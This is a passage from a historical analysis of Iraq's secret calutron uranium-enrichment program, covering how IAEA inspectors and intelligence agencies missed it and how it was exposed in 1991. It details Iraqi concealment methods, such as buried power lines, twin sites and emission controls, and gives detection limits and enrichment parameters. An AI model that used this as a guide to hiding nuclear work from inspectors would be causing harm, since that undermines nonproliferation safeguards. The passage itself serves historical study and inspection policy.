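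The agency's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services, and Davis and Kay think the agency would probably have rejected intelligence if anyone had offered it. Hooper traces this reluctance to the Board of Governors, through which member states oversee the agency. The board held that inspectors should not use information that only some states could provide. Member states were therefore partly responsible for the agency's ignorance, because they didn't share what they knew and their representatives had told it not to use such information.

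The conflict of interest is harder to judge. None of these accounts mentions an inspector who noticed something at Tuwaitha and was told to ignore it, but the agency was certainly cautious. Hooper recalls that people at headquarters were convinced the agency must at all costs avoid a reprimand from the board for overreaching.

The agency might have found the calutrons by accident if it had been bold enough to ask Iraq in 1989 or 1990 to explain its centrifuge purchases. Some early centrifuge experiments had taken place at Tuwaitha, where the separators were running, so the agency might then have asked to see more of that site. Iraq could have refused or cleared out the building, but other governments would have learned something even from a refusal. Baute guesses, more modestly, that the agency could have learned that something was going on but would have needed greater rights of access to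 discover most of it.

### The reforms, applied to Tuwaitha and Tarmiya

In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections, including at undeclared sites. A year later the agency requested one in North Korea, whose account of its plutonium did not match the inspectors' measurements. The board backed the request, but North Korea refused.

Special inspections could legally have covered both Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, but someone would first have needed a reason to choose the right building at Tuwaitha, or to choose Tarmiya from all the industrial plants in Iraq.

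Hooper thinks the 1993 board meeting on North Korea mattered more for letting the agency use intelligence from member states in its ordinary work. At the meeting, the agency showed the board satellite pictures that a member state had provided. The board had already tolerated the use of such intelligence in Iraq after the war, but only because it regarded the UN mission there as disarmament, not safeguards. In the 1980s, this reform would have helped mainly with centrifuges, because governments had no warning about calutrons to pass on.

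Environmental sampling works even if no one has guessed the enrichment method. An inspector wipes a surface with a very clean cloth, and a laboratory looks for uranium or plutonium particles as small as a thousandth of a millimeter. Natural uranium is everywhere, but uranium with altered isotope proportions can only come from nuclear work. Hooper, who managed the reform program that introduced the method, calls it probably the most important technical measure in the history of safeguards. His team tested it with help from about a dozen countries and invited every member of the board to read the full results in his office, but only the Iranian and Israeli members came. In June 1995 the board accepted sampling at places already open to inspectors, and routine use began in 1996.

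According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the IAEA believes that environmental sampling would "easily" have revealed Iraq's weapons work in the 1980s. This is probably right for Tuwaitha after January 1986. Inspectors could have wiped surfaces only in the four places they inspected, but people, equipment and air currents carry particles from room to room, and field trials sometimes detected a plant's activities from several kilometers away. Calutrons also leave behind unusually depleted uranium, and dust containing it helped to expose the program after the war.

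Environmental sampling may not have exposed the secret work easily, since Iraq took steps to limit emissions from Tuwaitha. The Office of Technology Assessment also points out that Iraq might have put the work elsewhere if it had expected inspectors to take samples. That would have made the program more expensive and perhaps easier to notice in other ways.

Sampling at declared sites would have missed Tarmiya, which Iraq had never declared. Inspectors can also sample air, water or plants over a wide area, but the Washington Institute estimates that this can detect a small enrichment plant from at most about 30 km away, depending on the weather. Tarmiya was farther than that from Tuwaitha, on the other side of Baghdad, and its few separators had run for less than a year when the war began.

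The Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards, brought the largest change in access. A state that accepts it must describe every building on a declared nuclear site and let inspectors into any of them at short notice. It must also report some work that involves no nuclear material. Baute writes that, with such powers, the agency would have kept Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right, though Iraq might have done the work elsewhere.

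A less noticed reform changed when states must report new plants. Under the old arrangement, which still applied to Iran when the Washington Institute described it, a state had to report a nuclear plant 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The new rule requires a report 180 days before construction begins. Iraq would presumably have ignored this rule too, but an inspector or intelligence agency that recognized Tarmiya could have shown a violation during construction, before any uranium arrived.

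After the war, the agency found about thirty sites in Iraq where nuclear activities had taken place. Iraq had declared only Tuwaitha. The Additional Protocol lets inspectors ask to take samples at undeclared places they choose, so in principle it could have allowed them to visit Tarmiya. But a state may decline to sign it, as Iran did at first. Even if Iraq had signed, someone would first have had to notice Tarmiya, an industrial plant on the Tigris, and question its purpose.

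## Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat seen from outside

Tarmiya was too big to hide. Its main hall, about 80 by 120 m, stood above ground beside the Tigris, among other large buildings that a Yugoslav company took four years to design and build. Anyone with regular satellite pictures of the area north of Baghdad could have watched the plant go up. But Iraq hid much of the electrical supply, the feature most likely to distinguish Tarmiya from an ordinary factory.

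The plant was also close to the capital. Davis and Kay place it 45 km north of Baghdad, and FAS places it 30 km to the northwest. The coordinates in the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) put it about 30 km north of the city center and about 45 km from Tuwaitha, so Davis and Kay may have given the distance from Tuwaitha by mistake.

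### What a picture would have shown

Iraq intended the main hall, which inspectors called building 33, for the 70 first-stage separators. A transformer building stood on either side. Farther south was a smaller hall, building 245, for the 20 second-stage separators, with its own transformer building. Most of the other large buildings were for chemistry. The IAEA thought one of these might have been for processing uranium tetrachloride. Another had machines for washing objects the size of a separator's vacuum chamber, and a third was for recovering uranium for reuse.

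The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a report by the team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, describes Tarmiya as externally complete by January 1991. Overhead pictures taken shortly before the 1991 war would therefore have shown a finished industrial site with one very large hall, a smaller one, and several buildings that could have belonged to a chemical works.

The most informative equipment was indoors. In building 33, the IAEA's inspectors found two 10-tonne cranes, two 25-tonne cranes and a supply of cooled, purified water. Two parallel platforms, each 5 m by 60 m, ran along the hall about 3 m above the floor. The inspectors thought the platforms could have held about 100 separators, with their vacuum pumps on the floor below, but Iraq had planned for 70.

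The first inspectors found it unusual that buildings with an exceptionally powerful electrical supply stood beside buildings equipped for large-scale chemistry. Few industries need both, although chlorine plants and aluminum smelters do. An analyst who could see only the outside would have had trouble noticing the combination.

The chemical buildings had massive air filters, and FAS reports that one facility filtered its exhaust three times. The IAEA presumed that the filters were meant to save valuable enriched uranium and keep telltale isotopes from escaping. They would have affected dust or air sampling but made little difference to the analysis of pictures, since large ventilation equipment is normal at a chemical plant.

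Tarmiya also looked unprotected because, unlike the heavily defended Tuwaitha, it had no air defenses or rings of fences. Davis and Kay write that inspectors learned only later that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. Guards on the approach roads could keep strangers out without a fence around the plant. An analyst who expected a secret nuclear plant to look like Tuwaitha would have had little reason to pick out Tarmiya.

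### The cover story

FDSP, the Yugoslav state company that designed and built Tarmiya, thought it was building a factory for heavy military equipment. It specialized in such plants and had often worked for Iraq's military industries. According to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, the Iraqis told the company that the large workshops would contain heavy machine tools that needed a lot of electricity. This was a good cover story because it explained the size of the halls and the power supply, which the builders were bound to notice.

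Iraq also kept the builders away from the nuclear program. FDSP's client was a state company, Auqba bin Nafi. The Yugoslav engineers drew up the designs in its offices, and the drawings never left. At first an engineer from the EMIS program passed his requirements through a senior engineer at Auqba bin Nafi. The Yugoslavs noticed that this senior engineer often needed someone else's advice on technical matters, and they concluded that another company, probably from Western Europe, was supplying the technology. Later the EMIS engineer posed as the project's new supervisor and dealt with them directly.

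FDSP and its electrical subcontractor, EMO-Ohrid, handed over finished buildings in groups. Their staff could not enter a building after its handover, so they never saw a separator. If a Yugoslav manager asked what a building was for, the Iraqis called it a "technological hall" or something equally vague. Iraqi officials later said that the company rarely asked and seemed to have a policy of not asking.

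The work began in September 1986 and stopped in September 1990 because of the UN embargo. By then almost all the buildings were finished. The contract was worth over $100 million, but Davis and Kay put the cost of the whole complex at $2–3 billion. The builders could not have guessed from their own share how much Iraq was spending on the site.

Engineers from EMO-Ohrid, the Yugoslav firm that supplied and installed Tarmiya's electrical equipment, knew more about the site than any analyst of satellite pictures could. They must have had a fair idea of how much power the main hall could draw, which was about 132 MW for a floor area of 9,600 square meters, or nearly 14 kW per square meter. A workshop full of heavy machine tools rarely needs a twentieth of that. An intelligence officer could have learned about the discrepancy by talking to one of these engineers, but would first have needed a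 reason to ask about a Yugoslav construction job in Iraq.

### How much electricity Tarmiya could use

Davis and Kay report 132 transformers of 1 MW each in the two buildings beside the main hall. (A scanned copy of their article runs the numbers together as "1321-MW".) According to a photo caption, one building had 64 doors with a transformer behind each, which would make 128 for the pair, but the difference is too small to matter. Another 25 transformers, of 1–2 MW each, served the second-stage hall.

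Together these could supply 157 to 182 MW, which agrees well with the 175 MW that Davis and Kay give for the on-site substation. The IAEA's estimates of more than 100 MW for the main hall and about 40 MW for the smaller one also fit.

FAS instead mentions a 150-MW substation several kilometers away and says that Tarmiya had "no visible electrical capacity". Davis and Kay also mention a distant substation, which fed the one on the site through an underground 30-kilovolt (kV) line. The 150 and 175 MW may therefore be the ratings of two different substations. If Davis and Kay are right that one stood on the site, FAS must mean that the electrical equipment was hard to recognize from outside, which is plausible because so many of the transformers were behind doors.

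The underground line is the clearest sign that Iraq was trying to mislead people who looked at pictures. A factory that needs more than 100 MW normally receives it at 100 kV or more, through an overhead line. The pylons lead straight to the factory, and an analyst can follow them and get a rough idea of the capacity from their size. Lowering the voltage increases the current. To carry 175 MW at 30 kV, a three-phase line needs at least

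175,000,000 / (√3 × 30,000) ≈ 3,400 amperes

One buried circuit at this voltage typically carries several hundred amperes, so a fully equipped Tarmiya would have needed perhaps five to eight circuits side by side. Iraq is unlikely to have chosen such an awkward and expensive way to supply a factory to save money. The trench would have been visible while it was open, but an observer could as easily have taken it for a water main trench.

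Even if analysts had learned Tarmiya's electrical capacity, they would not necessarily have found it alarming. At full power the plant would have drawn 175 MW, about 2% of Iraq's roughly 9,000 MW of generating capacity in 1990. An aluminum smelter uses about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of metal, so 175 MW is enough for one producing about 100,000 tonnes a year, which is not a large smelter. A big electric arc furnace, which melts scrap steel, can draw 50–100 MW, so a steelworks with two or three would need about as much power as Tarmiya.

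But smelters and steelworks are easy to recognize by their heaps of raw material, storage yards for finished metal, and usually a railway or a dock. A plant that could use as much power as a smelter but had no sign of ore, scrap or metal would have been hard to explain. An analyst needed to know the plant's electrical capacity to notice this contradiction, and Iraq had buried the best evidence of it.

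### How much it was using in 1990

Tarmiya never came close to using its full capacity. Only 8 of the 70 first-stage separators had run before the war, and none of the second-stage machines had. If the power used in the main hall rose in proportion to the number of machines, the load was about

132 MW × 8/70 ≈ 15 MW

This is an estimate from the design, since no measurement of the actual load is known. It should be roughly right for the magnets, which probably used most of the power. The four ion beams in each separator, at 150 milliamperes each and 35,000 volts, needed only 21 kW, about 1% of the separator's share of the transformer capacity.

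The power supply at the Tuwaitha laboratory provides a rough check. According to the IAEA, building 80, where Iraq developed the separators, had a 7.4-MW supply, and the inspectors guessed that about five separators had operated at Tuwaitha. That comes to about 1.5 MW per machine, or 12 MW for eight. But the Tuwaitha machines were smaller, and the building's supply also served other equipment.

The true load at Tarmiya could easily have been half the estimate, because engineers usually install more transformer capacity than they expect to use. Cooling and ventilation that ran regardless of the number of separators would have raised the load somewhat. The load must also have varied a good deal, since the machines ran only intermittently.

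| | Full design | Eight separators, late 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical load | up to 175 MW | about 15 MW |
| Share of Iraq's generating capacity | about 2% | about 0.2% |
| Aluminum smelter with the same load | 100,000 t a year | 9,000 t a year |
| Arc-furnace steelworks with the same load | 3 million t a year | 260,000 t a year |
| Current in a 30-kV supply | 3,400 amperes | 290 amperes |

The steel figures assume 0.5 MWh per tonne, and both comparisons assume the plants run all year. No aluminum company would build a smelter as small as the one in the last column, but a steelworks of that size would be ordinary. So would a cement works producing a million tonnes a year, which also uses a little over 10 MW. One buried circuit could have supplied all the electricity Tarmiya was using.

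Iraq added the eight separators at roughly one a month, so the load would have risen gradually, by about 2 MW a month. Even an analyst with perfect information about the national grid would have had to spot a change smaller than the extra air conditioning load on a slightly hotter day.

Waste heat would have been no easier to find. Nearly all the electricity a calutron uses ends up as heat, and infrared cameras can detect warm buildings and warm water. But if Tarmiya discharged 15 MW of heat into the Tigris when the river was flowing at 1,000 cubic meters a second, the water would have warmed by less than 0.004 °C once it had mixed. The water at the outlet would have been warmer, but small warm outlets are common on a river that runs past factories.

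Even inspectors who had been inside Tarmiya misjudged its progress. In July 1991 the IAEA reported their opinion that the plant had never operated and had been 6 to 18 months from starting up. Iraq then admitted that the eight separators had run. The inspectors' mistake was understandable because, according to FAS, Iraq had removed the machines and poured fresh concrete over traces of them. But it also shows how little the plant had done before the war.

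Analysts looking for a secret plant could have learned much more from its installed electrical capacity than from its electricity use. In 1990 the plant drew little power, but its transformers, cables and substation were already large enough for 70 separators.

### Ash Sharqat, the second chance

Iraq then built most of the plant again at Ash Sharqat as a spare. According to the Iraq Survey Group, it could also add to Tarmiya's output when required. Thorne calls the site a remote mountain plateau. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks reports that it was so isolated that the workers were to live in a housing complex about 18 km away. Al Fao, an Iraqi military construction company, built the site, so this time intelligence agencies had no foreign builder to question.

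*Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination* (2000), an American intelligence study by the Persian Gulf War Illnesses Task Force, confirms that the unfinished plant at Ash Sharqat held no nuclear material. It therefore had no emissions, waste heat from separators or product. Overhead pictures were the best chance of learning about the plant, and they could show only buildings.

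But a repeated layout is itself a clue. A very large hall with annexes, near a smaller hall with its own annex and some chemical buildings, could have many uses, but finding the same buildings on a remote plateau in another part of the country rules out a good number of them. A government doesn't normally duplicate an ordinary facility, such as a repair shop, at a remote site before finishing the first one. It builds a copy when it wants twice as much of the product or fears that an enemy will destroy the original, and Iraq had already lost Osirak to an air raid. An analyst who noticed the match still wouldn't have known what the buildings were for, since a government might also duplicate a missile plant or a chemical weapons plant. But any of these possibilities would have justified a much closer look at Tarmiya.

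Whether anyone could have noticed the connection between Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat depends on how alike they looked, and Kay has described this in two ways. He and Davis wrote that Ash Sharqat contained "identical buildings". But in a list of Iraqi deception methods that the Middle East Policy Council quotes, Kay cites the two sites as his example of buildings with the same plans and purposes that Iraq deliberately made to look different.

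Both statements can be largely true. According to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, Iraq used Tarmiya's designs for the buildings and utilities but spread the buildings over three widely separated subsites because of the terrain. The individual buildings were therefore probably very similar, even though the sites were laid out differently. An analyst comparing the general layout would have missed the connection, but measuring the largest roofs might have revealed it. Kay's wording suggests that Iraq also altered the outsides of the buildings. If so, the changes can't have been drastic, because he and Davis called the buildings identical.

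It is less clear that Iraq spread out the buildings to deceive anyone. The terrain could explain the spacing, and that explanation seems to come from the Iraqis themselves. If Iraq wanted a spare plant to survive an air raid, it also had a good reason to choose a site where the buildings had to stand far apart.

Some evidence suggests that people could recognize the likeness once they were looking for it. Davis and Kay write that, after Tarmiya's importance became clear during the war, large air raids destroyed both it and the site with the identical buildings. They don't say how the planners chose Ash Sharqat, but their wording suggests that someone had matched the two.

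Iraq had a cover story for Ash Sharqat too. In *Lettre datée du 7 août 1991, adressée au Secrétaire général*, its UN ambassador, Al-Anbari (1991), relayed his government's claim that it had given up the idea of separating isotopes there and had planned to use the site for plastic coating. This is hard to believe, because Iraq had been building the plant from Tarmiya's designs and had nearly finished it. The claim also conflicts with Iraq's own declarations, as the Iraq Survey Group reports them, that it planned to install separators at Ash Sharqat after finishing the installation at Tarmiya.

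### Concealment or the wrong expectations

Kay thought that the Iraqis understood fairly accurately what American collection systems could detect and how experts interpreted the results. The Middle East Policy Council offers one explanation: the United States had passed satellite intelligence to Iraq during the war with Iran, which gave the Iraqis a good idea of what American satellites could see. Kay's list of their methods is as follows:

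- putting up buildings inside other buildings (Tuwaitha)
- making buildings with the same plans and purposes look different (Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat)
- hiding power and water lines to mislead people about a plant's use (Tarmiya)
- disguising whether a site was in operation (Al Atheer, the center for bomb design)
- making a plant seem unimportant by leaving it apparently unguarded and undefended (Tarmiya)
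- sharply reducing the emissions that left a site (Tuwaitha and Tarmiya)
- moving important equipment, dispersing facilities and putting some of them underground

Tarmiya used four of these seven methods, which is strong evidence that Iraq designed the plant to avoid detection by satellites. But some of the features also had practical uses. The filters saved uranium, and a plant inside a military zone did not need its own fences. The buried power line is better evidence of deception because it is hard to justify on other grounds.

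Despite these measures, American analysts or their allies identified Tarmiya during the war as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory, according to Davis and Kay. They had evidently seen that it was large and might matter, but they considered only the kinds of secret plant they expected Iraq to have, which did not include a calutron plant.

The May 1991 inspection is better evidence that concealment was not the main problem. The first inspectors could walk through the buildings and see the cables, cranes and rows of electrical connections that had been out of sight. Iraq told them that building 33 had been a transformer factory. Thorne reports that they noticed the huge electrical load and the many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit this story. This was the most important clue, but they did not know what it meant. Perricos, who led the inspection, told PNNL that the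 group came back saying Tarmiya was a chemical plant that had "nothing to do with nuclear".

A veteran of the Manhattan Project recognized the plant from the inspectors' photographs. Perricos remembers him sorting the pictures into two piles, one for the large hall and one for the smaller, and explaining that the large hall was for low enrichment and the smaller for higher enrichment, as at Oak Ridge. The pictures showed the insides of the buildings, and by the time experts studied them, information about an Iraqi EMIS program had begun to reach the inspectors, so this was not a fair test of what an analyst could have done before the war. But his knowledge of Oak Ridge, which the other people who had seen the same rooms lacked, seems to be why he recognized the plant and they did not.

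The wrong expectations were therefore probably the bigger obstacle, though the concealment made them harder to correct. In its infancy, Tarmiya used about as much electricity as a cement works, and no pylons led to it. According to the Middle East Policy Council, intelligence agencies had always assumed that they would detect an EMIS program at that stage because the technology was so large and used so much energy. Anyone who believed this could take the absence of an obvious plant that used a lot of electricity as evidence that Iraq had no such program.

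An analyst who had seriously considered calutrons in 1989 would have done better to start with the layout at Oak Ridge than with power consumption. The analyst would have looked for a large hall and a smaller one, each with space nearby for many transformers, and chemical buildings near both. Tarmiya would probably have been one of several Iraqi sites that matched this description. The Yugoslav engineers could then have said how many transformers they had installed.

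## How the program was found in 1991

American planes bombed both calutron plants, apparently before anyone in Washington understood what the plants were for. Iraq's use of electromagnetic separation was discovered only after the war, through a defector, satellite pictures, inspectors who chased a convoy, and uranium dust. Iraq admitted to the program on 7 July 1991, less than eight weeks after the first inspectors arrived.

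### A stray attack on Tarmiya

When the air campaign began in January 1991, the American list of nuclear targets consisted of Tuwaitha and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. Analysts had noticed Tarmiya but thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. According to Davis and Kay, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets into Tarmiya's largest building early in the war. Reconnaissance pictures then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out.

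The pictures showed that the building held something Iraq badly wanted to save, so an analyst could tell that the site mattered without suspecting uranium enrichment. The pictures did not show what Iraq was saving, since it would presumably have emptied a missile factory just as fast. Large air raids on Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat followed, and Iraqi staff at Tarmiya later told inspectors that B-52s had taken part.

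The Americans may have recognized Ash Sharqat as Tarmiya's twin, but the bombers attacked it as a suspected ballistic missile plant. Analysts could have matched the buildings and still believed both sites made missiles. On 2 March, two days after the fighting stopped, a list of places to hit if the bombing resumed included Ash Sharqat among the nuclear targets. So someone had connected it with the nuclear program, though not necessarily with calutrons, more than two months before the first inspection.

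The number of known nuclear targets grew from two to eight during the six weeks of war. At the end, the Defense Intelligence Agency counted five of the eight as destroyed, two as damaged and one as still working. By the end of October 1991, however, UN inspectors had found 21 facilities that had taken part in the program. The damage assessment may have been accurate for the eight targets, but it could not cover facilities that were not on the target list.

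Iraq had built one of the missed sites, Al Furat, to produce centrifuges rather than calutrons. In October 1991 the Pentagon said that allied planes had never attacked Al Furat, because analysts had taken it for a general industrial plant, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). Western governments missed the factory even though they knew that Iraq was buying centrifuge parts, so expecting the right technology was evidently not enough to identify an ordinary-looking building.

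### The inspectors' first visit

Security Council resolution 687, which set the cease-fire terms, required Iraq to declare all its material and equipment for nuclear weapons. On 18 April Iraq replied that it had no weapons-usable material. Nine days later it admitted having some nuclear material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about, but still concealed the calutrons.

The first team, 35 people, began work in Iraq on 14 May. Thorne writes that one of its first objectives, based on information from governments, was to trace a suspected centrifuge program. At Tuwaitha the team split into two groups, one of which looked for the reactor fuel with little difficulty. Iraqi staff helped with the measurements and showed the inspectors the farmland where they had buried irradiated fuel at the height of the bombing.

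The other group found almost nothing in the buildings, which had been stripped of equipment. Some appeared to have been damaged further after the air raids. Debris from elsewhere was scattered on the ground, and there were traces of burned records inside and outside. Davis and Kay add that the Iraqis had bulldozed rubble from neighboring buildings into several of the structures. By the time a second team came in June, the physics building was gone.

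Iraq was open about fuel already in the agency's records, but it was demolishing the ruins next to that fuel. The inspectors could reasonably conclude that Tuwaitha had housed something worth hiding, though the demolition had removed most of the evidence that might have identified it.

At Tarmiya the team heard the story that the plant was a transformer factory. The visit ruled out both wartime explanations for the plant, but did not settle what it was for. Four of the five major buildings had clearly never held any process equipment, and nothing about the fifth, the main hall, suited centrifuges or missiles.

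Davis and Kay write that the power supply and the layout of the hall suggested EMIS, but they published this a year later, when the program was already widely known. Perricos's recollection that the team saw no connection with nuclear work in May is probably more accurate, since a team leader has little reason to invent something so embarrassing. Even so, the inspection was useful because it showed that Tarmiya was a very expensive plant whose purpose the team could not explain.

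### The defector and the calutron veterans

While the first team was still in Iraq, a man fled the country and said that he had worked as an electrical engineer in a huge EMIS project. Davis and Kay do not name him or say which government he told first. He named the method, which the pictures and purchases had not revealed. His being an electrical engineer made him a good witness, because much of a calutron plant consists of magnets and power supplies.

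The defector was still only one witness, and defectors sometimes exaggerate their importance or tell their hosts what they want to hear. It counts slightly in his favor that nobody in the West wanted to hear about calutrons. His claim was also easy to test, because calutrons would have required very large magnets, an unusual supply of electricity and a good deal of uranium chemistry. Inspectors had just photographed a plant with the electricity supply and the chemistry.

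Experts who had worked on the wartime American calutrons then studied the photographs of Tarmiya's buildings. Nobody looking for centrifuges would have thought to ask them. A history page from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge names one such expert, John Googin, a chemist who worked there for almost fifty years from May 1944. In 1991 he helped review the inspectors' data and photographs, and according to the page he quickly identified the places where Iraq was trying to build electromagnetic plants. He may have been the veteran whom Perricos watched sorting the pictures into two piles, but neither account says so.

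The Y-12 page is a tribute, and its claim that missiles destroyed all the sites Googin identified is impossible, because the bombing had ended more than two months before the inspectors took their photographs. The page's main point still holds, since Thorne confirms that calutron experts from the Manhattan Project evaluated the photographs.

### Magnets on trucks

Immediately after the first team left, reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha. Davis and Kay report that during May and early June people repeatedly buried, uncovered and moved such objects near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. Observers counted more than 20 discs on trucks and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxed equipment under tarpaulins.

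The discs were pole pieces from the separators' magnets. Davis and Kay say the poles were 4.5 m in diameter. *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery*, a 1992 Los Angeles Times report, says the discs were 12 feet (3.7 m) across and each magnet weighed 40 tons. A solid iron disc 4.5 m across and weighing 40 tons would be about 30 cm thick, so both accounts describe the same sort of object. The newspaper loosely calls the discs calutrons.

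The hall at Tarmiya had hidden the magnets from above, but outdoors they were easy to spot, and every move required cranes and heavy transporters. Iraq would probably have done better to leave them buried. It may have feared that inspectors would return and search the area around the two sites, but each time it moved the magnets to find a safer place, satellites could detect them again.

The second team, led by David Kay, arrived on 22 June to find the discs. The next day it went to a military camp at Abu Ghraib, just west of Baghdad, where intelligence indicated the discs were. Guards refused to let the team in. The inspectors photographed boxes through the fence and, while driving around the camp to take more pictures from a distance, heard heavy equipment starting up inside. After the UN protested, Iraq opened the gates on 26 June, but the camp was empty.

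During the delay, an American satellite recorded cranes lifting dozens of discs onto tank transporters, which took them to another camp about 10 km away, according to the Los Angeles Times. Washington sent Kay a coded message through the inspectors' logistics base in Bahrain. Kay later called this the beginning of a unique relationship, in which intelligence agencies gave "raw intelligence data to people who didn't have security clearances".

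Until then the inspectors had always given at least six hours' notice of a visit, which left the Iraqis plenty of time to move equipment by truck. On 28 June they drove unannounced to the gate of a military transport compound near Fallujah. Guards again refused them entry but allowed some of them to climb a water tower inside the fence. From there they saw about 100 trucks start up and leave through the back of the compound into the desert.

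Other team members followed the convoy and caught up with it on a motorway after a 30 km detour around the compound, partly through village markets. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that much of the equipment was uncovered and several trucks had stalled. The inspectors photographed the whole convoy. Plainclothes security men fired on those with cameras, stopped them and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film.

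When the UN asked to inspect the trucks, Iraq assembled a different convoy at Fallujah. The inspectors spent two days documenting that this convoy did not carry what they had photographed.

The chase mattered because it gave UN inspectors their own close-range photographs, which the Security Council could use without relying on a secret American satellite. It told American analysts little about where the magnets were, because they had already seen the discs from above. Davis and Kay say that the photographs and Iraq's behavior established that Iraq was violating the resolution and had a major undeclared program. The satellite could follow the trucks but could not show what was in the boxes. Without its pictures, the inspectors could have searched military camps for months and still not found the right one.

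This cooperation exposed the inspectors to accusations of spying. Later that year, after inspectors had reported findings directly to the US State Department, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, accused Kay of working for the CIA. The UN apologized for the direct report. Kay denied that anyone was spying on Iraq but conceded that some teams had included technicians on loan from intelligence agencies.

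### Iraq's declaration of July 1991

A delegation that included Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, went to Baghdad in early July to demand a full declaration. It got no immediate result, and the third inspection team began work expecting more obstruction. But the evidence was now hard to deny, and Iraq faced growing pressure for tougher sanctions. On 7 July Iraqi officials gave the team leader a list of equipment and its locations.

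The declaration covered three enrichment methods, EMIS, centrifuges and chemical enrichment, as well as the separation of a few grams of plutonium. Iraq maintained that none of this violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A week later it added a list of factories that had made parts. (Davis and Kay write at one point that Iraq admitted its enrichment programs in May, but this must be a slip, since elsewhere they place the admission after the chase at Fallujah.)

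Inspectors then went into the desert in midsummer to check the list. *Iraq Isn't Telling All, U.N. Team Says*, a Los Angeles Times report on the third team's findings, describes how Iraq had removed the telltale equipment from three nuclear sites and handed it to the army, which took it to remote places, destroyed much of it and buried it. Some of it was no longer recognizable, but the magnets survived better. According to Thorne, the Iraqis had tried to blow some of them up, but the iron was too thick.

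The declaration was far from complete. Blix said that Iraq had admitted to enriching about half a kilogram of uranium, but that he could not be sure this was all of it. Iraq's later figures for Tarmiya and Tuwaitha add up to about 1.3 kg. The third team also thought Iraq had probably not revealed the full extent of its centrifuge work.

Iraq said the program was meant to develop its industry and make fuel for research reactors and future power plants. The team replied that the technology suggested Iraq specifically intended to produce highly enriched uranium. Until September, Iraq continued to deny that it had worked on a bomb. That month, inspectors searched two buildings in Baghdad at dawn on successive days, one of them across the street from hotels where the inspectors had been staying for months. They found the program's personnel and purchasing records, along with design calculations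 for an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze the bomb material.

Iraqi guards kept the team in the parking lot for four days before the two sides agreed to copy the papers. About 70,000 pages went to Vienna. The July declaration had disclosed the calutrons, but Iraq had not admitted why it wanted them. The captured documents forced it to acknowledge in October its weapon studies and the purpose of Al Atheer, the center for bomb design.

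### What the uranium dust showed

Iraq could bury a magnet, but removing every particle of uranium from a building was much harder. The inspectors took wipe samples from equipment and walls, and collected soil, plants, water and debris. The IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, handled the samples. Donohue and Zeisler, who helped direct the work there, describe it in *Dans les coulisses* (1992). The first eight inspections produced 464 samples of dust, soil and construction materials and another 389 of nuclear material.

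The chemists first sorted the samples using methods that left them intact. They measured gamma rays, which reveal many radioactive isotopes, and exposed the samples to X-rays, which make uranium emit X-rays at characteristic energies. The X-ray method could detect about a millionth of a gram of uranium per square centimeter. But ordinary soil contains about a millionth of a gram of uranium per gram, so the chemists needed to know which isotopes were present, and in what proportions, for a uranium detection to mean much.

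To do that, they dissolved the filter paper from a swipe in nitric acid, purified the uranium where necessary and put it into a mass spectrometer, which turns atoms into ions and sorts them by mass. Many mass spectrometers sort the ions with a magnet, as a calutron does, but with tiny quantities.

Dissolving a whole swipe gives only the average of everything on it, which is a particular problem with calutrons. The machines only sort the isotopes, so dust from all parts of the process can average out to something like natural uranium. For example, a mixture of 89% strongly depleted uranium, with 0.06% uranium-235, and 11% enriched uranium, with 5.94%, gives

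0.89 × 0.06% + 0.11 × 5.94% ≈ 0.71%

That equals the natural value. Measuring single particles avoids the problem because each particle usually keeps the composition of its source material. Government laboratories in several countries made these measurements for the IAEA, and Donohue and Zeisler call the method extremely useful.

The results included enriched and extremely depleted uranium that matched nothing Iraq had declared. The enriched uranium showed that Iraq either had an enrichment program or had obtained material from one. The depleted uranium gave a better clue to the enrichment method.

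Every enrichment plant leaves depleted uranium behind. In a centrifuge or diffusion plant, engineers choose how many stages to use to extract the remaining uranium-235 from the waste. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the methods in commercial use left about 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. In a calutron, the pocket that collects uranium-238 can contain very little uranium-235 after a single pass.

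| Sample | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.71% |
| Waste from commercial enrichment plants | about 0.3% |
| Ion sources from Tarmiya | 0.71% |
| Most depleted collector fragment from Tarmiya | 0.06% |
| Most enriched collector fragment from Tarmiya | 6.84% |
| Solutions from Tarmiya's tanks, buried in bottles | 0.09–5.8% |

The Tarmiya values come from Donohue and Zeisler. The chemists scraped about a gram of powder from the graphite collectors with a razor blade and washed the uranium out with acid. Fragments of one collector ranged from 0.06% to 5.94%, a hundredfold difference that would be very hard to explain by any method other than electromagnetic separation.

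A centrifuge plant could in principle also produce waste with 0.06% uranium-235, but its operators would have little reason to do this. The section that strips uranium-235 from the waste would need almost three times as many stages as it does for 0.3%. By the standard formula, making a kilogram of 90% HEU would take about 345 units of separative work instead of 193, though it would use 138 kg of natural uranium instead of 218 kg. Iraq had plenty of natural uranium and hardly any working centrifuges, so it would have made little sense to use more centrifuge capacity to save uranium.

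Laser separation was a more serious alternative, because it too can pick out one isotope almost cleanly. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore writes that the depleted uranium must have come from electromagnetic or laser separation. Nobody believed Iraq was ahead of Western laboratories in lasers, which left EMIS. Even then, experts took a while to accept that anyone would use such an old and wasteful method. *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), in the IAEA Bulletin, says that only electromagnetic separation could have produced the material, which is the same conclusion in less careful wording than the Office's.

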